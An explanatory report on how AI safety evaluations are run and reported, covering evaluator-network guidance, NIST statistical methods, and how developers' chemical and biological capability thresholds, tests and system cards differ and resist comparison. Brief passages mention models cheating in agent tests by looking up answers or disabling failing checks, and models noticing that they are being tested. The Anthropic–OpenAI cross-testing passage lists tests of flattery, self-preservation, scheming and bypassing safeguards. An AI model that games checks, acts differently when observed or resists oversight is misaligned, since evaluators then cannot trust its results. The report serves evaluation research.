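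NAAIMES applies the same principle to AI graders and asks evaluators to compare the graders' verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how much disagreement is too much. Dubois and colleagues also found the sample size hard to choose. They used a quarter of their data and listed the question as unsolved. The size affects how precisely evaluators can estimate the rate of disagreement. If a grader disagrees with people about 10% of the time, an evaluator needs to check roughly 380 answers to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. With 50 answers, the margin would be about eight points.

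Logs can also reveal cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online or disabling a check that its program fails. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the environment and scanning transcripts for shortcuts. These scans work only if the logs are complete, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context as the most common obstacle.

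The test environment sometimes reveals to a model that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. Evaluators can search for such clues, but they still have no good way to measure whether a model is aware of a test when it doesn't say so.

### What the guide leaves to others

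The guide is voluntary. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, although developers run most of the tests that inform their own safety decisions. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, so it gives no advice on writing new ones, such as an institute's private questions about biological weapons. It also does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to RAND for human uplift studies.

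The most noticeable omission is agent tests, since the Network's last joint exercise was entirely about agents. NAAIMES considers many of its practices suitable for agents but refers readers to other sources for problems specific to them, such as the software that connects a model to its tools. Future guidance should at least cover agents. The guide covers languages even less, with no rule about them, although they were one of the eight areas of consensus and the subject of the Network's second exercise.

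Several members addressed the open questions from San Diego in papers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that tests of a complete system must fit the setting where people will use it. A model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service system built on it may invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund. A measure that suits one agent can also mislead evaluators about another. Checking the order of steps makes sense for an agent that must follow a fixed procedure, but an agent with more freedom may reach the right result through different steps.

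This makes a universal pass mark unlikely. The Singapore AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators identify failures they won't accept, however rare, and judge the rest against a baseline such as an earlier version or human performance. It concedes that results from such tailored tests are hard to compare and calls for shared reporting standards.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible, including any conflict of interest, but withhold dangerous material and techniques for defeating safeguards. Evaluators could share some of what they withhold with governments or the developer. They should also keep a large proportion of their test questions private, because developers might train models on imitations of any they publish. The paper suggests that impartial bodies such as the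 Network's members hold the private questions.

The French institute, INESIA, gave advice on testing with scarce resources. According to AISI's summary, INESIA recommends that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light testing and go further only if they see a reason. A *Science* paper that the July guide also cites approaches the problem through EU law. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026), it adapts the legal principle of proportionality, and one of its criteria is whether a test provides enough information about a specific risk. Both approaches help an evaluator decide whether to run a test, but evaluators who need to inform different decisions may choose different tests.

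The Canadian paper also mentions a contribution from the EU AI Office, apparently about which risks and opportunities to test for. The flexibility of report templates seems to be the only open question without its own paper, though the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

### Where NIST's other documents pull

NIST's newer documents on evaluation don't all converge on a single method. NIST AI 800-3, a final report on statistics from February 2026, is strict about definitions but flexible about formulas. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that a benchmark score can measure two different things. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, while "generalised accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

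The two have different margins of error. Suppose an evaluator asks n questions, k times each. Let B be the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. If the n questions are a random sample from a much larger population, the variance of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, W / (nk)
- for generalised accuracy, (B + W/k) / n.

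Asking the same questions more often reduces W/k but does not reduce B. The Canadian paper gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its generalised accuracy. If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. Two institutes could each publish one of these results from the same data and both be right, so a rule that only requires "uncertainty" doesn't make their reports comparable.

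NIST also tried a method that treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. With 22 models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems, but their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems. This is close to what the Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report. NIST did not require the method, writing that there was "no one-size-fits-all formula".

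NIST AI 200-2, a draft that was open for comment from August to October 2026, allows more variety. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) justifies this by the wide range of AI uses, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". Two hospitals could use the framework and produce results that nobody can compare. It would standardise how they plan a test, which may be enough for a hospital choosing software for its own staff.

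By contrast, NIST's testing programme with blind datasets tests every participating model on the same hidden material through the same interface. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS reports that the first of the programme's four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results.

### Principles everyone can sign and rules that change a score

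The Network's advice became more specific between February and July 2026, but it still leaves many of the choices that determine a score to the evaluator.

| Subject | San Diego consensus | July guide | Still up to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State it in advance | Define the ability and what the test excludes | What to test |
| Prompts | Match them to the purpose | Tune on separate questions and record each change | How long to tune, and how to divide the questions |
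| Grading | Check the quality of results | Compare AI graders with people | Sample size and acceptable disagreement |
| Uncertainty | Include an estimate | Run several trials and report margins of error | Number of trials and type of accuracy |
| Records | Let others repeat the work | Keep full logs, settings and code versions | How much to publish |

If the pilot had followed the San Diego principles, Singapore would have had to check its work, which might have exposed the error on GSM8K, but all three institutes could have kept their different prompts for SQuAD 2.0. Under the July guide, the American team would also have had to tune its prompt on separate questions and record its changes, and each team would have had to say whether it was measuring best or ordinary performance. The 9.4-point gap might well have remained, but readers would have had a better idea of what it meant.

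Governments have good reasons not to prescribe everything. A prompt that suits this year's models may hold back next year's, and a developer can train for a test that never changes. A fixed AI grader may also become unavailable, and NFHA's housing evaluation would stop working if a provider withdrew its grading model. Broad principles avoid these problems, and ten governments with very different resources can sign them. But they also allow an evaluator who checks ten of an AI grader's verdicts to claim to follow the same good practice as one who checks a thousand.

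The Network could set stricter procedures without prescribing exact prompts. Members could publish a common split of each benchmark's questions, limit the number of prompts an evaluator may try, and set a minimum number of verdicts for people to check. These rules would still apply as new models come out, and each could change a score or show that the score is less trustworthy. They would also cost money, and while a large institute can pay people to check 380 answers in every language it tests, many of the new evaluators NAAIMES wrote the guide for probably cannot.

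## Why AI developers' evaluations are hard to compare

The Network's guide is not binding, and each company that builds advanced models tests them in its own way. The differences are easiest to see within a single area of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each company publishes a framework that sets capability thresholds. With each major model, it also publishes a "system card" or "model card" that reports some of the test results.

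The table compares Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google last revised in April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and some details of Google's approach come from its 2025 documents. There are newer models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an October card for Gemini 4 Argon.

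| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: a substitute for scarce experts in developing new ones | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: help for experts with new threats, or doing the whole job without people | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route |
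| Tests | Red-teaming, an exercise with teams of biologists, automated tests | Separate sets of tests for High and Critical, plus others for information only | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment |
| Elicitation | Two to 24 hours and one or two million tokens per attempt on the CB-2 tests | Advice to outside testers on getting the best from the model; deliberately simple prompts in one exercise | Extra software and tools like those that products may use |
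| Safeguards | Off for red-teaming and where refusals would lower scores | On in some versions, off in others | The threshold assumes none |
| Testers | Mostly Anthropic, with outside experts | OpenAI and several outside organisations | Google, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| What triggers action | A judgement on all the evidence | A judgement, which may be that OpenAI cannot rule the level out | An alert threshold, then the capability level itself |

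### Similar thresholds, different questions

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Both companies therefore apply extra safeguards on the assumption that their models could help beginners. They could still disagree about a weaker model, because OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools from 2021, before chatbots were widely used, while Anthropic's definition specifies no baseline. A tester using Anthropic's definition could compare the model with last year's chatbots and find that it adds much less help.

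Google's 2025 framework described the people who might misuse a model by their resources instead of their training. A definition based on training would classify a wealthy group with no scientists, or a poor biologist, differently.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical level has a second route, in which the model completes the work by itself with laboratory equipment. A model that could run a laboratory but had no original ideas might therefore reach Critical without reaching CB-2. OpenAI has begun to evaluate laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to carry out several weeks of harmless laboratory work without guidance. OpenAI has not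 yet decided what result would be concerning.

The thresholds also change over time. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Even when a threshold is precise, developers must still decide which test results would show that a model has reached it. Mythos 5.1 passed most of the marks Anthropic had set for "notable" performance on automated tests. It beat the average expert on virology questions and outscored three-quarters of 57 skilled people on a genetic sequence design task. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because red-teamers found weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Weighing the evidence this way is reasonable, because performance on a two-hour task reveals little about how a model would do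 in a long research project, but it doesn't produce a score that other companies can compare with their own.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same decision about Anthropic's next model but complained that the company had not explained what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic has deliberately chosen to rely less on such cutoffs. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a February 2026 policy change that shifted emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds to overall risk.

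Two companies with the same evidence could also reach opposite ratings if they apply different burdens of proof, with one acting when it cannot rule out a danger and the other waiting until it can show the danger. When OpenAI tested a model's cyberattack skills in 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic takes a similar approach to CB-1, admitting uncertainty and assuming the model reaches that level. For CB-2, it concluded that the model fell short, but it still restricted access to some biology abilities.

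Google has an alert threshold below its capability level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack skills but not the capability level. Readers who see that a company's model has "reached a threshold" therefore need to know which kind.

### The same test with different scores

Many of the tests are private. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics has never published the sequences in its two tests, and OpenAI's Bio-Probe test relies on 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. Rivals therefore cannot run these tests. Descriptions of tests also vary in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists developers' tests side by side in a table. One entry on cyberattacks lists eight challenges that measure four skills, while another mentions only "threat modeling exercises"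 and a general way of constructing challenges.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical virology, comes closer to being a common test. Anthropic runs it on its own models, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

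That three-point gap probably means very little. When Anthropic updated its software for the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. The figures for human experts also differ slightly, at 22.1% in Anthropic's card and 21.6% in SecureBio's report.

Refusals also make scores hard to compare. SecureBio left refused questions out of its calculation. A model that refused 10% of the questions and answered 61% of the others correctly would score 61% by SecureBio's rule but 55% if refusals counted as wrong answers. SecureBio's rule suits a test of what the model knows, while counting refusals as wrong is a better measure of the help an ordinary user would get.

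The tools and time a model receives can matter as much as the questions. On the sequence-design task, Anthropic normally gave each model two hours and one million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in another version, which allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight reports from earlier attempts. In Dyno's second test, models predict whether altered forms of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic ran this test with five combinations of software and training data, and Mythos 5.1 did best in some and slightly worse than Opus 5 in others. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test with the same name, but its score would be comparable only if the sequences, software and time limits also matched.

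Companies also change a test from one model to the next. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI experts on a problem in agriculture, and seven of nine participants considered the task impossible without the model. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 had two new problems, which 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants considered impossible without the model. The rise from 78% to 81% and 88% is weak evidence of progress, because the tasks and people had changed and one or two different answers would remove most of the gap.

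### Which version of the model

Developers often make a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure its abilities without refusals affecting the results. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a "railfree" version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable, so even a product's name may not tell a reader much about the model's abilities.

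SecureBio's tests for OpenAI show how much a result can depend on which version of a model is used. SecureBio measured how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused to help users evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The railfree version never refused. An early version with its separate biology filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in that condition had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start. The refusal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore 0%, 2.1% or 100%, depending on the version.

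Removing safeguards may also affect the ability testers want to measure. Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and the company suspects this version had worse judgement than the one it released. It found similar weaknesses in the released model but said the difference made it somewhat less confident in its conclusion. A company that red-teams its final model avoids this problem, but it may mistake refusals for inability.

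Results also depend on which experts rate the model. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, replacing one of them could change the result more than testing a different model would.

### Secrets and deadlines

Some differences between developers' evaluations would remain even if every company wanted to remove them. A developer that fully explained how it got the best score from its model would reveal prompts, software and perhaps training methods that rivals could copy. Companies also pay for private data and expert time to build tests, and a test loses some of its value to them once everyone has it.

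Comparison is even harder when developers withhold findings for security reasons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas with a railfree model in a secure environment. The experts used simple, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at devising new threats, but withheld the findings because publishing them could be dangerous. That is sensible, but it means nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the exercise or judge whether two other experts would have agreed.

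Release schedules leave little time for joint work. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received the launch candidates on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A company that first had to agree on its method with two rivals would probably have missed the launch. Google published or updated 16 Gemini model cards between February and early November 2026, although most were for smaller or specialised models. Anthropic says it may leave out slow work, such as trials with human participants, when a model is not at the frontier.

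Developers can also revise their evaluations after publishing them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may update its evaluations. OpenAI (2026) published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, changed some of its alignment tests within three weeks, and put the new results in an appendix. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs the date of each card as well as the score.

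### Why sharing doesn't pay

A company that makes its tests comparable has to clean up the code, document the settings, pay for extra runs and perhaps give away a good test. Its rivals can then use the result for free. Economists call this a collective action problem, because each company does best by leaving the work to others, but all of them end up worse off when they all do so.

Suppose that preparing a test for common use costs a developer 3 units and brings a benefit of 2 units to each of two developers, A and B. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

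| | B shares | B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| A does not share | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by holding back and 1 by sharing. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and loses 1 by sharing. A therefore holds back, and so does B, and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if both shared.

If a government or foundation subsidized more than 1 of the 3 units, each company would prefer to share regardless of what the other did. Repeated interaction could also help if each company shares as long as the other has done so and stops permanently once the other holds back. If q is the chance of another round, continued sharing is worth 1/(1 − q), while holding back brings 2 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when q is at least one half. But this arrangement works only if each company can tell whether the other has shared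 its best test or an old one, which secrecy makes hard to check.

The example doesn't fit every kind of standard. A common format for results may be useful only if both companies adopt it, so a company that stays out gains nothing from its rival's effort. In that case, both will adopt the format if each is confident that the other will. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could provide that confidence fairly cheaply. Getting companies to share good private tests is harder and probably requires money or a legal duty.

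A specialist supplier can spread some of the cost across developers. SecureBio, for example, develops tests and uses them on models from several companies, and Anthropic runs some of the same tests itself. This way, developers don't have to hand their own work to rivals, though SecureBio still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

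In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. In August, both published posts titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The tests examined the models' behavior and did not measure dangerous capabilities, although some of Anthropic's misuse tests included requests for help with biological weapons.

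Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse to a worrying degree. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass safeguards, invented facts or schemed.

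The companies tested each other's models without agreeing on a method, so their results barely overlap. Neither company presented the results as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models, and how to prompt them, much better than its rival's, and had developed its tests largely on its own models. OpenAI said it aimed to learn what kinds of worrying behaviour a model might attempt, not to estimate how likely that behaviour was in real use.

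OpenAI's test for invented facts shows why it would have been difficult to rank the two companies. Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Under a shared protocol, the companies would have had to agree on that comparison before the test.

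The exchange was still useful, because an outsider's test can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. It also shows that two competitors can cooperate when the models are already public and the tests reveal few secrets. Cooperating on unreleased models or tests of dangerous knowledge would be much harder.

### What access allows an evaluator to do

An outside evaluator can apply one method to several companies' models, but only if each company provides suitable access. The US institute, CAISI, has gone furthest in obtaining this access. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. The agreements build on earlier, renegotiated partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some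 of unreleased models.

These terms affect what CAISI can measure. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, so it can test ability without refusals interfering. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. CAISI could therefore give the same secret test to every company's model, which no developer can do. But the public would see little of the comparison, and other members of the Network might not see much more. The announcement also doesn't mention a common protocol, and its focus on national security leaves out many of the risks that other countries care about.

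Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried having outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

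An embedded evaluator can see which tests a company ran but did not publish, and how hard the company tried to get a good score. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to explain differences that their system cards would not reveal. But its access terms differ, and a method that requires free access to staff and records at Anthropic may not fit the scope agreed with OpenAI. Redactions could also remove the settings readers need to compare results. Standard access terms would make comparison easier even if the companies kept their own tests.

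An evaluator with more limited access can still control its own method. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but decided for itself how to test. Outside testers also study different subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes work by the UK AISI and Apollo Research on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. That work cannot be compared with SecureBio's work on biology.

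### China's separate scale

China is not a member of the Network, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the country's leading laboratories, published a comparable framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. A model below both lines is in the green zone and may be used normally with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. For a model in the red zone, the framework calls for a halt to development or release.

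This resembles Google's use of an alert threshold below a capability level. But the consequences differ because Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High mainly require safeguards and do not stop a release.

In an accompanying technical report, the Shanghai laboratory applied its method to models from several companies and found none that had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. These results are easier to compare than company system cards because one team ran all the tests. But the team had no special access to the versions that American companies keep for internal testing, so it could not test them as CAISI can. Nobody has established whether the laboratory's yellow line corresponds to the CB-1 threshold used in San Francisco. The two sides could find out without sharing dangerous material by testing the same downloadable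 model and comparing their ratings.

### The case for keeping methods different

Making evaluations comparable has drawbacks, and some of the variety among developers is useful. When a standard test has important consequences, companies have a reason to train for it, which can raise their scores without improving the ability being tested. SecureBio has produced a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass by shortcuts. It needed both versions to check whether shortcuts explained GPT-6.2 Astra's result. The model scored about 61% on each, which suggests that they did not.

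A standard can also keep a weak test in use. Anthropic plans to retire one of SecureBio's older tests, on evading DNA screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. If a regulator had required that test, Anthropic might have to keep reporting a score it distrusts. But a developer that is free to update its tests may still not do so. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, says that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, to the reviewers' knowledge.

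Shared blind spots are a more serious danger because tests with the same flaw can agree, and readers can mistake that agreement for reliability. Suppose two companies each run a test, the error in each result has variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error in the average of the two results then has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If the errors are uncorrelated, adding the second result halves the variance. If both companies use the same flawed test, ρ is close to 1 and the second result barely reduces the variance.

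The 2026 biology tests show how using different evaluation methods can be useful. Anthropic's red-teamers and OpenAI's two pandemic experts used different prompts on different models, and both groups found the models weak at producing new ideas. The methods had so little in common that a flaw in a shared test cannot explain the agreement. An automated test alone would have made Mythos 5.1 look more alarming.

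Supporters of standards can reply that developers should run a small common set of tests and remain free to add their own. Anthropic already does something like this on its sequence-design task. It began reporting new measures because it found that they separated recent models better, but it kept the old ones for its thresholds so that readers could compare results with those in earlier cards and with human performance.

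The core would need more than a list of tests. The VCT is already close to a common test, but its scores are still hard to compare, so companies would also have to agree on the software version, how to treat refusals, the time and tools allowed, and the model version. An outside body could keep the questions private and replace some of them each year, while retaining enough old ones to compare results across years. That would limit training for the test and prevent bad questions from staying in it indefinitely.

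The core would also have to be small, because it would take time away from other tests. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and a core that took ten of them would leave little time for the unusual tests that find shared blind spots.

Letting developers add tests of their choice brings back some of the discretion that a core set of tests is meant to reduce. A developer with a worrying core result could point to reassuring results from the tests it chose. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about CB-2, weighing high automated scores against the judgement of red-teamers. Its conclusion may well be right, but readers cannot tell good reasoning from an excuse unless the company states before testing which results would outweigh which.

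## Rules for reporting evaluations, voluntary and legal

A reporting standard aims to have developers describe their tests in the same way, even if they test in different ways. Medicine already has such a standard in the CONSORT guidelines, which set out what a report on a clinical trial should contain but leave the choice of trial to the researchers.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Such overlaps are rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one source. When several organisations reported a score for the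 same pair, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time, and because settings were missing, readers often cannot find out why.

Reuel and colleagues fill in their records automatically from existing sources. They argue that forms and checklists duplicate evaluators' work and have rarely caught on. But software can only collect what somebody has published, so evaluators still need to know what to publish.

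### STREAM and how it scores a report

The most detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks is STREAM ("Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns no points if it omits any of the minimum information, half a point if it gives the minimum, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the rest. The information must be in the report itself, so a company that leaves out how human experts did on a benchmark gets no credit for that figure even if the benchmark's original paper contains it.

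Suppose a company's report contains this invented entry:

> This test measures whether the model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It is relevant to the threat of novices producing a known pathogen. Biologists with doctorates at a named university wrote its 120 multiple-choice questions. We gave all 120 to a version of the released model without safeguards, and it refused none. We told it to reason step by step, and it scored 71% on average over five runs (95% confidence interval 67–75%). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 54%.

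Only 15 of the criteria apply to this entry. Six others cover grading by humans or AI, which multiple-choice questions don't need. Two more require an explanation when a test has no human participants, but this test had them. The last five criteria concern the report as a whole.

| Group, with its number of criteria | What a report should disclose | Score | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
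| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat in question, the scores that would rule danger in or out, an example question | 0.5 of 3 | Why the test suits the threat, any decisive score, an example |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, details of any graders | 2.5 of 3 | Whether anyone checked the answer key |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | 1.5 of 3 | How the tested version's ability compares with the released one's, any mention of tools or sampling |
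| Performance (3) | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions | 1.5 of 3 | Why it reports the average, whether the company tried other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or another point of comparison | 1 of 3 | How the company recruited them, the uncertainty of their score, their time and resources |
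| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | Scored once per report | |

The entry gets 7 points out of 15. Which criteria it meets is more informative than the total, which treats every criterion as equally important. The model seems to beat the virologists by 17 points, but the comparison would mean much less if they had only ten minutes and no internet access, and the entry doesn't include their time limit or whether they could go online. Some points are also easy to earn. The company could gain a full point just by explaining why it did not test the model under other conditions. The confidence interval also gets full credit, although the entry doesn't specify whether it covers only these 120 questions or similar questions in general, which could make it about twice as wide.

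STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can meet the standard, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. They consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. STREAM does not fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, although an appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies.

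### What three developers disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers these three because they were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

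| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Disclosed, for example | Omitted, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a change it made to another test's format | A labelled confidence interval for the VCT |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the VCT, a threshold for each benchmark | A sample question from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
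| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | A labelled confidence interval for the VCT | Human scores |

The audit used 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it merged alternatives such as human and AI grading. For eight of the 23, at least one report gave full information on at least one test. For another eight, the most any report gave was partial information. No report met any of the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

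Omitting a detail about a test's format can change what readers conclude. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which a model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the models. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it had departed from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only afterwards.

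Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One caveat is that the experts had taken the harder version of the VCT.

All three auditors had helped write STREAM, but they found that applying it still took some subjective judgement. To limit this, two of them scored most tests separately, then all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment.

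Nobody seems to have published a second audit against STREAM, so it is hard to tell whether reports have improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some later cards support this. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gives time and token limits for its sequence-design task. Developers seem to have been slower to explain what results would change their conclusions. In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have mattered for Mythos 5.2, which is the same information that Reed and colleagues had looked for in the Claude 4 report.

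The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) examines eight developers' newer reports, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It records details such as flexible token limits and success within five attempts, but it compares the reports with European rules rather than with STREAM, so its findings cannot show how much any company's reporting has changed since the spring.

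### What to withhold, and from whom

Developers have a serious reason to leave details out of evaluation reports, because a full account of how a model helped with a biological task might help an attacker. Even reporting that a certain kind of misuse is feasible might draw attention to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses this by matching the amount of detail to the audience.

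The public gets the research question, a general description of the method, the kind of participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which may include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, also get complete threat models, detailed methods and a general account of how the evaluator improved the model's performance. Only those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer or sometimes a government agency, learn of a model's specific weaknesses and see private datasets. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

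These tiers help sort the omissions in the 2025 reports. The Forum recommends that public reports on benchmarks include one example question, with any dangerous details blacked out. This advice probably dates from March 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, yet none of their reports that spring included an example question. Security alone is therefore a weak explanation for the omission. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also have worried about test questions leaking into training data, but a single question would do little damage.

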